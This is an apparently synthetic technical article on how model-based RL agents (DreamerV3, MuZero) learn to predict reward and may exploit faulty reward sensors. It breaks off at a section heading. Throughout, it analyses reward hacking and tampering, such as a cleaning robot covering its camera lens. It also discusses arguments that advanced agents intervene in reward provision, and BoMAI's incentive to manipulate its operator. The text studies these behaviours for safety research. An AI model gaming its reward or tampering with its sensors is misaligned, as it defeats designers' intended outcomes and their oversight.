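# Learned world models and the exploitation of faults in reward sensors

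## How an agent learns to predict its reward, and how a reward sensor can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. The reward comes from a reward sensor, which can be a camera, a game's score counter, a suite of software tests, a person giving ratings, or a separate neural network that has learned to imitate such ratings. Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts the results of their actions and often the reward as well.

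Reward sensors are sometimes wrong. A model that accurately predicts a faulty sensor will predict high reward in situations where the sensor wrongly registers it, and an agent that relies on the model may steer towards those situations. Whether this happens in practice and whether someone looking inside the network could tell are separate questions, but both depend on how these models work.

### Learning a policy, and learning a model as well

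At each time step $t$ an agent receives an observation $x_t$, such as a camera image, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. Its policy, $\pi$, is the rule that turns what it has observed into a choice of action, usually by giving each option a probability. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau}\, r_{t+\tau}$$

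Here $\tau$ counts steps into the future, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from then on.

Model-free methods learn a policy, a value estimate or both directly from experience. In the classical model-based method, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the agent first learns one model of how the state changes and another of the reward that comes with each change, then plans with both. The main advantage is that the agent needs fewer real trials. Oh (2026) points out in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that real trials in robotics and driving can be slow, expensive or unsafe, and that a model lets the agent practise without them.

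A model-free agent has to reach a state where its reward sensor is wrong before the reward there can shape its behaviour. A model-based agent may be able to find a route to that state by combining experiences it has never had in sequence.

### DreamerV3, step by step

DreamerV3 is a widely known agent of the model-based kind. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran it with one configuration on more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a hand-made curriculum. (*Nature* later published the work as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.) It has three networks: a world model, a critic that estimates value, and an actor that is the policy. Six equations define the world model:

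$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Sequence model:}\quad & h_t = f_\phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{Encoder:}\quad & z_t \sim q_\phi(\,\cdot \mid h_t, x_t)\\
\text{Dynamics predictor:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p_\phi(\,\cdot \mid h_t)\\
\text{Reward head:}\quad & \hat r_t \sim p_\phi(\,\cdot \mid s_t)\\
\text{Continue predictor:}\quad & \hat c_t \sim p_\phi(\,\cdot \mid s_t)\\
\text{Decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t \sim p_\phi(\,\cdot \mid s_t)
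\end{aligned}
$$

The letter $\phi$ stands for all the learned parameters of the world model, and a hat marks a prediction. In the formulas, $\sim$ means a random draw from a probability distribution, and the dot stands for the quantity being drawn. The pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is written as $s_t$.

At each step in Minecraft, the observation $x_t$ is a 64-by-64-pixel image, along with the player's inventory and a few numbers such as health. The reward is mainly one point for each of twelve milestone items on the way to a diamond. The sequence model computes the recurrent state $h_t$, which serves as the model's memory, from the previous recurrent state, the previous latent state and the previous action. The encoder then uses $h_t$ and $x_t$ to compute probabilities, from which the model randomly draws a set of discrete codes. These codes are the stochastic latent state $z_t$.

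Together $h_t$ and $z_t$ make up the latent state $s_t$, the model's compressed description of the situation. From $s_t$ alone, the decoder tries to reproduce the observation, the reward head predicts the reward, and the continue predictor gives the probability that the episode continues. The dynamics predictor predicts the latent code $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, before the observation arrives, which later allows the model to run without observations.

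Training adjusts $\phi$ on recorded stretches of experience, each 64 steps long, to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal L(\phi) = \mathbb E_{q_\phi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}\big)\Big]$$

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} &= -\ln p_\phi(x_t \mid s_t) - \ln p_\phi(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln p_\phi(c_t \mid s_t)\\
\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q_\phi(\,\cdot \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\|\, p_\phi(\,\cdot \mid h_t)\,]\big)\\
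\mathcal L_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,q_\phi(\,\cdot \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p_\phi(\,\cdot \mid h_t))\,]\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

$\mathbb E_{q_\phi}$ is an average over the codes the encoder draws, and $T$ is the length of the stretch. The prediction loss $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is small when the model gave high probability to the observation, reward and continuation that occurred. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and sg ("stop gradient") holds one side fixed so that training moves only the other. The dynamics loss pulls the dynamics predictor towards the encoder's codes, and the representation loss pulls the encoder, a tenth as strongly, towards codes that are easier to predict. The floor of 1 stops both terms from affecting training once the divergence falls below 1. Without it, the model could make its codes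 trivially predictable by removing information from them.

The $r_t$ in the prediction loss is the recorded output of the reward sensor. No term in the loss represents whether the agent completed the task.

The decoder also matters because the reconstruction loss requires all information about the observations to pass through the hidden state, according to a summary of the algorithm in *MuDreamer* (2024). The loss encourages this but doesn't guarantee it, since Hafner and colleagues warn that pushing too hard for predictable codes loses fine detail. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping the latent state, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. So a DreamerV3 latent state probably contains a good deal of information about a scene that is irrelevant to reward.

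The actor then learns inside the model. Starting from a recorded situation, the actor picks an action, the sequence model updates the memory, the dynamics predictor supplies the next code in place of the encoder, and the reward head scores the result. Repeating this gives an imagined rollout. The main text sets the horizon at 16 and the table of settings at 15, which would fit 16 states with 15 actions between them. To account for rewards beyond that horizon, the algorithm mixes predicted rewards with the critic's estimates:

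$$R^\lambda_t = \hat r_t + \gamma \hat c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\big), \qquad R^\lambda_T = v_T$$

$T$ is now the length of the rollout, $v_t$ is the critic's value estimate, $\gamma$ is 0.997, and $\lambda$, at 0.95, sets how far the estimate relies on predicted rewards before falling back on the critic. The critic learns to predict $R^\lambda_t$, and the actor learns to raise

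$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\mathrm{sg}\Big(\frac{R^\lambda_t - v_t}{\max(1,S)}\Big)\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\,\mathrm H[\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)]\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the actor's parameters, $s_t$ is the latent state, $S$ is the typical spread of returns, and H is entropy, a measure of randomness, with a small weight $\eta$ that keeps the actor exploring. In words: an action becomes more likely when its imagined return beats the critic's expectation.

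The reward sensor is not used in this loop. Real rewards affect the actor only indirectly, through their use in training the reward head and, at a lower weight, in training the critic on recorded experience. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples actions from the actor without looking ahead. Any "planning" by such an agent to exploit a sensor fault therefore took place in imagined rollouts during training.

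DreamerV3 keeps acting while it learns, so new experience can correct errors in its model. Its successor, Dreamer 4, can learn without new experience. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a transformer world model on recorded Minecraft play, added a reward head, and improved the policy using only imagined rollouts. The agent learned to obtain diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without interacting with the game during training.

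### MuZero, a model with no decoder

MuZero, the system of Schrittwieser and colleagues, also predicts reward from a learned hidden state, but it has no decoder. Three functions, all with parameters $\theta$, make up the model:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf p^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function $h_\theta$ turns past observations $o_1,\dots,o_t$ into a first hidden state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g_\theta$ takes a hidden state and a candidate action $a^k$ and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state, with $k$ counting imagined steps. The prediction function $f_\theta$ returns a policy $\mathbf p^k$ and a value $v^k$. Training minimises

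$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k_t) + l^v(G_{t+k}, v^k_t) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf p^k_t)\,\big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The three terms in the bracket penalise errors in the predicted reward, value and policy. Their targets are the observed reward $u$, a return $G$ computed from later play, and the policy $\pi$ produced by a tree search. The last term, scaled by the constant $c$, discourages large parameters. The experiments used $K = 5$. Unlike DreamerV3, MuZero searches each time it chooses an action, with 800 simulated continuations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games.

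This loss trains the hidden state only to support correct predictions of reward, value and policy, so the state doesn't have to describe the scene. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) formalizes the idea behind such systems. Two models are equivalent, relative to a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they yield the same updates to value estimates, even if they represent the world differently. A model may therefore drop any distinction that doesn't affect those updates.

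*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes adding a decoder to MuZero, with an observation-reconstruction loss, and rerunning a subset of the experiments. Initial learning was faster in all but one environment and the model became more faithful, while the role of planning stayed much the same. But a decoder could matter a great deal when a reward sensor is faulty, because two situations that earn the same reward may look quite different on camera.

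### Observed reward and true reward

Both algorithms learn to predict whatever number arrives. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero's target as "the true, observed reward", and in chess the two adjectives have no occasion to come apart. In a house they can. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, separate them formally. Each state $s$ of the environment has a true reward, which measures the outcome the designers intended, and a corruption function $C_s$, which converts it into the number the agent receives:

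$$R_{\text{obs}}(s) = C_s\big(R_{\text{true}}(s)\big)$$

Where the sensor works, $C_s$ returns the true reward. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so $C_s$ returns the maximum there whatever the true reward is. Another example is a real agent in a boat-racing game, which got a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

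An agent cannot detect the corruption from observed rewards alone. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true reward in every state is replaced with 1 minus its old value, and a new corruption function cancels the change. The agent observes exactly what it did before, but the good states are now bad. The paper uses this to prove that if the designers cannot rule out any possibility in advance, no policy does much better than the worst one. Every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum, where regret is the shortfall in true reward against an agent that knows the facts. A robot that distrusts the shower and bakes cakes instead has no better reason to trust the reward from cakes. To do better, an agent needs assumptions about the sensor or information from another source, and the paper finds that richer data can sometimes overcome systematic sensory errors completely.

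### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes, and so might close its eyes instead of cleaning. We can add numbers to this example. The robot starts in a dirty room and gets 1 point for each step in which its camera sees no dirt. Cleaning the room takes 8 steps, and covering the lens takes 2. The robot earns nothing until the dirt is out of view. Once the room is clean it stays clean, and once the cover is on it stays on. The robot's world model predicts 15 steps ahead, about as far as DreamerV3's.

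The agent observes a reward of 1 per step when the room is clean or the lens is covered, but the true reward is 1 only when the room is clean. Covering the lens starts to produce observed reward six steps sooner than cleaning the room does.

The same camera supplies the robot's observations, so covering it also blinds the robot. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent has some reason to leave a shared sensor of this kind alone, since it may need the information. That reason is weak here because once the lens is covered, the robot has nothing left to do that requires sight.

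### Three failures that look alike

An agent can have different reasons for predicting a high reward for a dirty room. People tend to call all of them "reward hacking", but they have different remedies.

| The robot's situation, with the floor still dirty | Predicted reward | Observed reward | True reward | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It parks facing a bare wall | 1 | 1 | 0 | Sensor fault |
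| It spins on the spot, which removes the dirt in imagined frames only | 1 | 0 | 0 | World-model error |
| It rewrites the program that counts the points | 1, if the model has learned the effect | 1 | 0 | Interference |
| It covers the lens | 1 | 1 | 0 | Sensor fault, reached by interference |

A sensor fault is a set of situations in which the sensor reports success but the intended outcome has not occurred. The world model can predict the sensor's readings in these situations perfectly. More data from the same sensor will not reveal the fault, because the data will match the model's predictions.

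An error in the world model is a different matter, since the real sensor does not pay either. Oh describes how errors can build up over an imagined rollout and bias the agent's decisions, an effect that often goes by the name of model exploitation. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, split the damage into two parts. Let $J$ be a policy's discounted return in the real environment and $\hat J$ its return in the learned model. Under certain smoothness assumptions,

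$$|J - \hat J| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + B\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the largest error in predicted reward, $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest error in the predicted next state, and $B$ grows with how sharply the dynamics, the reward and the policy respond to small changes. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, a reward head that is wrong by 0.01 at every step could shift the return by as much as 3.3. That is a worst case. The bound held in all 525 of the configurations the team tested, but at the median it overstated the gap about 65-fold.

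The reward in this inequality is the one the environment returns, which for the robot is the camera's reading. Even if both errors were zero, the covered lens would still be a problem, because the model would exactly predict the readings of a camera that is wrong. The paper also shows that random noise with an average of zero leaves the direction of policy learning correct on average, and more rollouts reduce its effect, whereas a systematic bias in the learned reward can push learning in a wrong direction that averaging cannot correct. This result applies to sensor faults because they are systematic biases relative to the true reward.

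*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) divides reward hacking into gaming, where the agent exploits a reward function that scores some undesired behaviour too highly, and tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. An agent might tamper with the feedback used to train a reward model, the observation the model evaluates, the code that implements the model, or the machine register that holds the result. Better measurement could in principle fix gaming, but preventing tampering may instead require more secure software and hardware.

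The 2019 paper on reward tampering explains why the covered lens counts as both a sensor fault and interference. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function itself from tampering with the function's input, and it classes a picture placed in front of the camera as input tampering. It also treats input tampering as a form of gaming, in which the agent fools the reward function by altering its input. So "sensor fault" describes the resulting state, in which the camera is wrong, and "interference" describes what the robot did to cause it. The robot can also exploit the same camera without touching it, by parking in front of a wall.

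### What evidence about a world model can show

If a trained robot covers its lens, an obvious explanation is that its model predicts reward when the lens is covered. This is the easiest claim to check, because a researcher can feed the model frames from a covered lens and read the reward head's output. Any accurate model of observed reward will make this prediction, provided that its training data included such frames or that it generalised to them. The prediction is also enough to explain the behaviour, since imagined rollouts that end with the lens covered score well early, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to high predicted reward.

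A stronger claim is that the model has a fault feature, an internal variable that differs between real success and a fooled sensor even when the observed reward is the same. A Dreamer-style model is likely to have some such variable, because its decoder must produce a clean floor from one latent state and a dark frame from the other. Researchers can look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations, or with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features. But the definition is easy to meet. A variable that tracks darkness would meet it, and would respond the same way to a clean room at night. Evidence that the model represents the fault *as* a fault would be a variable that takes similar values for a covered lens, a bare wall and a photograph of a clean floor taped over the camera, and a different value for a room that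 really is clean, lit or unlit.

The claim that the robot's behaviour depends on the feature requires the strongest evidence. Reading activations cannot establish it, so researchers have to add or remove the feature inside the network, a technique called steering, and see whether the robot acts differently. It may well act the same, because a clean room and a covered lens both earn one point per step, and in both the best next action is to do nothing. An actor trained on predicted return therefore gains nothing from distinguishing them, unless they lead to different futures, for instance if the cover tends to slip off after a few steps.

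## Theory: what predicting reward leads a model to represent

Whether a world model predicts reward for a covered lens depends on its training. Until something covers the lens, every recorded step of the cleaning robot's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. The outcome hypothesis is that reward depends on the state of the floor, and the sensor hypothesis is that it depends on the camera image. They predict different rewards only in unusual situations, such as when the lens is covered or the robot is parked in front of a bare wall.

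Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, build a general argument on this ambiguity. They find that an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The message is the reward, and the referent is whatever pleased the people who sent it. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased them. No observation can refute this, because every reward the agent received had been sent. An agent that concludes this has a reason to interfere with how rewards are sent.

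The outcome hypothesis is easier to test than the sensor hypothesis. If the robot receives 1 point while the lens is covered, that is strong evidence against the outcome hypothesis. If it receives nothing, it can rule out the camera as the source of reward, but a narrower version of the sensor hypothesis could still be true, in which reward depends on the number in a certain memory cell. The robot would have to alter that cell to test this version.

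### One accident with the lens

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.75 on the outcome hypothesis and 0.25 on the sensor hypothesis. (The numbers are only illustrative.) A month of ordinary cleaning doesn't change them, since both hypotheses gave every reward the same probability. Then a cloth falls over the lens while the floor is dirty, and the robot receives 1 point. Under the outcome hypothesis this had a probability of 0.01, to allow for the occasional glitch, and under the sensor hypothesis 0.99. Bayes' rule gives

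$$P(\text{sensor}\mid\text{1 point}) = \frac{0.25\times 0.99}{0.25\times 0.99 + 0.75\times 0.01} = \frac{0.2475}{0.2550}\approx 0.97$$

The odds in favour of the sensor hypothesis start at 1 to 3, and the accident multiplies them by 99, giving 33 to 1. A much more sceptical robot would become confident almost as fast. If it initially gave the hypothesis one chance in a thousand, it would reach 9% after one accident and 91% after a second, provided the two accidents were independent.

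The 0.97 is the probability of a rule for predicting observed reward. It does not measure whether the designers wanted the lens covered, and a robot that reaches this figure has made no mistake, because its reward does follow the camera. The calculation also leaves out a third hypothesis, that reward follows the floor except when something covers the lens. This hypothesis contains the fault explicitly, as an exception to a rule. It predicts the accident as well as the sensor hypothesis does, so the accident cannot distinguish the two, but pointing the camera at a bare wall could.

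Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent whose candidate models include every computable hypothesis about its environment. One of these hypotheses is that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Because this hypothesis is true, they expect it to come to dominate the agent's beliefs.

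AIXI is a mathematical construction that cannot be run, and the agents people build work differently. DreamerV3, for example, has a single reward head with one set of parameters rather than a weighted list of hypotheses. Before any accident, the head already outputs some number for a dark frame, and that number depends on how the network generalises. After an accident, training moves the prediction towards 1, perhaps slowly if there is only one such frame among millions. The Bayesian calculation gives how much the evidence supports each rule, but a network's predictions may change more slowly or more quickly than the calculation implies.

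### Six assumptions

The 2022 argument goes beyond prediction, to an agent that investigates where its reward comes from and takes control of the source. Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends the six assumptions behind it. In shortened form, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
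2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the sensor hypothesis.
4. Experiments that would tell the two hypotheses apart are possible, and cheap according to both.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one at a game, if winning is possible.

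Critics disputed the assumption about generating hypotheses. They argued that an agent may earn plenty of reward without trying to, in which case it doesn't need theories about where reward comes from. Cohen grants this for an agent that only plays chess, but asks how it could work for an agent that repeatedly faces unfamiliar video games and gets 50 tries at each. Such an agent has to work out what earns points in each new game. The critics also pointed out that most people don't devote their lives to maximising dopamine. Cohen answers that people have innate drives as well as learned ones.

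The video-game example seems right for tasks of that kind. It is less clear that an agent would keep considering the question when the scoring rule is familiar, though Cohen expects it would. Part of this dispute doesn't apply to a Dreamer-style agent, because its designers gave it a reward head that learns to predict observed reward regardless of what the actor is trying to do.

DreamerV3 does not meet the assumption about learning. It explores by keeping some randomness in its actions and never computes what it would learn from an experiment, so it would have to find out about the lens by chance. Some more advanced agents may not meet the assumption either. Cohen mentions agents that choose pessimistically under uncertainty and agents that training keeps close to human behaviour. The essay's deliberately optimistic estimates include a 40% chance that at least 40% of very advanced agents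 will break this assumption, the highest figure for any of the six assumptions.

Whether an agent has a bias against the sensor hypothesis depends on what it has to model anyway. For a program that has only ever seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory involving Earth, a computer and a memory cell, and Cohen agrees that such a program would probably dismiss the more complex theory. For the cleaning robot, the sensor hypothesis is the simpler one, because the robot can read "no dirt in view" off the current frame but has to remember parts of the room it can't see to judge "no dirt on the floor". If the network favours simple rules, 0.25 may be too low a starting probability for the sensor hypothesis.

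Whether a test is worthwhile also depends on whether the robot can remove the cover and whether the room will get dirty again. If the cover can never come off and the outcome hypothesis is true, the robot would lose every later point by testing. If the robot can remove the cover in one step, a failed test wastes 3 steps, two to put the cover on and one to take it off, and a successful one saves 6 steps compared with cleaning. At a probability of 0.25, the expected gain is 1.5 points and the expected loss is 2.25, so the robot should clean. But if the room will get dirty once more, leaving the cover on after a successful test saves another 8 steps, which raises the expected gain to 3.5 and makes the test worthwhile. This fits Cohen's view that short planning horizons directly cast doubt on the assumption that experiments sacrifice little reward.

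The remaining two assumptions matter when people try to stop the agent, or when controlling the reward would take a great deal of power. Neither condition applies when the robot can reach the lens cover. The full argument therefore requires much more than learning a sensor fault does. An agent could find the fault by accident and have a reward head accurate enough to retain it, without satisfying most of the assumptions on the list.

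### Penalising memory

If the data cannot settle which hypothesis is right, a designer might try to choose starting probabilities that favor one of them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent that takes this approach, called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its messages and enters rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent plans only for reward within the current episode, so all the rewards it plans for have been entered before it can affect anything outside the room.

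This works only if the agent's world model is consistent with it. Suppose that in one model the reward is what the operator gives, and in another it is what the computer has stored. Both fit the data as long as nobody has tampered with the computer's memory. An agent that used the second model might see a benefit in tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number.

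BoMAI handles this by charging models for memory. Each candidate model $\nu$ is a program that can use only $\ell$ cells of working memory while an episode is running, and unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight is

$$w(\nu) \propto \beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0<\beta<1$$

where a constant for each program, which does not affect the argument, is left out. With $\beta = \tfrac12$, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A model that follows events outside the room during an episode has to store them in the limited memory. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can put that work off.

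The paper calls a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. It then assumes that any model which is not benign, but is accurate enough about the agent's own behaviour, needs more memory than the true model. Under that assumption,

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P\big(\exists\, i_0\ \forall\, i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\ \text{is benign}\big) = 1$$

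where $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the model the agent considers most probable at the start of episode $i$. In words: with a severe enough penalty, the agent almost certainly settles on benign models sooner or later. The proof is short. Inaccurate models eventually lose out to the data, models that need more memory than the truth lose out to the penalty, and by assumption every accurate model that isn't benign belongs to the latter group.

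The argument depends heavily on that assumption. Cohen and colleagues support it with data from a public leaderboard of learning agents, where the memory use of above-median agents rose with the size of the environment. This shows that the assumption can be tested, but the data don't compare two models of the same room. The theorem also doesn't cover how the agent behaves before it settles, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

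There is a more basic limit for sensor faults, because a cover on a lens inside the room is not an outside event. A model that correctly predicts reward for covering the lens can therefore be benign. The paper similarly notes that BoMAI has an incentive to convince the operator whether or not its answer is correct. The paper does not discuss it, but the design suggests that the penalty might even work against a fault feature. Once the cover is on for good, a model can predict every later frame and reward by storing only the fact that the lens is covered. Remembering the dirt on the floor takes extra memory and does not improve any prediction.

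### When two situations can share one latent state

The pure sensor hypothesis predicts reward from one variable, whether the camera detects dirt, so it cannot represent a fault. To have a fault feature, a model must also track something that differs between a clean floor and a dirty floor on which the camera detects no dirt. The value equivalence principle behind systems like MuZero helps explain when training leads a model to do this.

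Its formal version uses the Bellman operator, a rule for updating value estimates. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to each state,

$$\mathcal T_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb E\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the action the policy picks in state $s$ and $S'$ is the state that follows. A learned model has its own version, $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$, which uses predicted rewards and predicted next states. In Grimm's definition, the model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

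$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v = \mathcal T_\pi v \quad\text{for every } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and } v\in\mathcal V$$

As either set grows, fewer models qualify. With every policy and every function included, only the true model is left.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the demand, requiring only that the model give each policy its correct value. Many models can meet this requirement even when it covers every policy. Any model that does so for every policy is good enough for planning, because its best policy is also the best policy in the environment. The paper proves that the relaxed requirement always admits extra models when part of the state never affects value, such as the background of an image. It also shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's error under this requirement.

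Now take the robot in its original world, where clean floors and lens covers are permanent. Both situations pay 1 point per step, so under every policy their value is

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \approx 333.3 \qquad (\gamma = 0.997)$$

A model could therefore merge "clean floor" and "covered lens" into a single state, "rewarded from now on", and still predict every value correctly. It would also predict that covering the lens reaches that state faster than cleaning the floor. Such a model predicts reward at the fault perfectly but has no feature that represents the fault. Once the lens is covered, the condition of the floor no longer affects value.

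This application is an inference, because value equivalence compares whole models over a given set of states, and Grimm leaves open whether the principle also leads to a matching way of representing states. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses state representations more directly. It describes a representation that gives two situations the same latent state when, for every action, the optimal policy has equal Q-values in both. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. In the robot's original world, the clean room and the covered lens meet this condition.

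The same ambiguity appears when researchers infer a model from values. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, point out that in a maze with one goal, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal, so the values don't determine which of two equally distant squares a move leads to. They prove that in a finite world without randomness, the values for a single goal are usually enough to recover the true transitions, as long as no two states have the same sum of reward and discounted future value. The clean room and the covered lens break that condition because the sum is 333.3 for both, so nobody could tell from the robot's values alone whether a given action had cleaned the floor or covered the lens.

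The merging argument could fail in several ways. Most obviously, the theory permits a model to merge the two situations but does not force it to. The network starts from two very different images, and unless it is short of capacity, it may keep representing the difference. The two situations may also have different futures. If the robot can take the cover off, doing so in the dirty room exposes the dirt and loses about three points before the cover is back on, while doing so in the clean room loses none. A model with correct values for every action would have to represent the two situations differently.

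In practice, a model may not learn about actions that the agent rarely takes. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) finds that MuZero's model predicts the value of a sequence of actions less accurately the less likely MuZero's own policy is to choose that sequence. A robot that almost always leaves the cover on would produce little data about taking it off.

Extra goals would also help. If the robot sometimes earned reward for filling its dustbin, cleaning and covering would no longer be worth the same under every goal. Letcher and colleagues recovered the transitions of FourRooms, a small grid world, almost perfectly from one goal when moves were deterministic, and 20 goals were enough in the most random version. With four position-based goals for Reacher, a simulated arm, they recovered accurate dynamics even for variables that no reward directly depended on.

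### What a decoder adds

A decoder discourages a model from representing a clean floor and a dark frame as the same state, since the two look different. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) places representations of experience in a hierarchy, from those that keep only enough information to choose the best action to those that can also predict or reconstruct observations. DreamerV3's objective requires the model to represent much more information than MuZero's does.

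The decoder is trained only to reproduce what the camera shows. With the lens covered, the frame is equally dark over a clean floor and a dirty one, and if the cover never comes off, no later frame will show the difference. The model needs to represent the darkness, but retaining information about the dirt would not improve its predictions of the frames. If a good enough photograph of a clean floor is taped over the camera, the frames also match those from an uncovered camera over a clean floor. The model could still retain information about the dirt from earlier frames, but this would improve its predictions only if the tape might fall off. If the cover sometimes slips, a model that retains this information can predict both the frame and the drop in reward that follow.

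A useful variable may be missing from the latent state. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) distinguishes whether a training signal can identify a variable from whether the trained state contains it, and finds cases where the state lacks a variable that the signal could identify.

There is also some practical pressure to drop reconstruction. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, places world models on a spectrum from faithful reproduction of pixels to states that keep only what matters for value, with MuZero near the latter end. Kim argues that reconstruction becomes a liability when a model spends limited capacity on details that are irrelevant to action. By that standard, the difference between a covered lens and a clean floor counts as an irrelevant detail. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a feature's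 irrelevance to reward is not evidence that it is irrelevant to safety. A fault feature is a clear example, since by definition the observed reward is the same with and without the fault.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

A robot with only one goal can ignore the floor under a covered lens, but an agent that people can give many different goals can ignore less of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent's policy must encode a model of its environment's transitions, even if its designers never gave it one.

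Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a sequence of up to $n$ such subgoals, and can also receive a choice between several sequences. It needs to be reasonably competent. For every goal in the set, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Write $P$ for the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ for the estimate that an outsider can extract from the policy. Then, for $n>1$,

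$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The extraction works by making the agent choose between two incompatible subgoals. Its first action shows which one it is more likely to achieve, and enough of these choices give an estimate of a transition's probability. For an optimal agent that can handle sequences of 51 subgoals, the estimate for a transition with probability 0.5 is accurate to within 0.1. For an agent that succeeds only half as often, it is accurate to within about 0.14.

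The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action accidentally covers the lens one time in a hundred, the same optimal agent's policy determines that probability only to within 0.02, so the estimate could be zero. The theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step, since Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind gives no useful information about the transitions.

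If the robot did qualify, and could both clean the floor and cover the lens on request, its policy would have to encode the difference between the two. This supports one part of the story, because general agents will tend to represent what covering a lens does to the world. But several of the theorem's conditions do not fit the robot as described. The agent must observe the full state, so it would always see the floor, even with the lens covered. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out a permanent cover.

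The theorem's environments have no reward function, and the agent receives each goal as an exact logical formula, so it never has to infer from a stream of points what the designers meant. Letcher and colleagues likewise assume that whoever extracts the model already knows the reward function. A policy could therefore encode perfectly accurate transitions for the floor, the lens and the cover without predicting which of them the points depend on. Since the outsider recovers the model by querying the policy, the result does not guarantee that any single internal variable represents the covered lens, or that a probe would find one.

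## Theory: when planning leads an agent to exploit the fault

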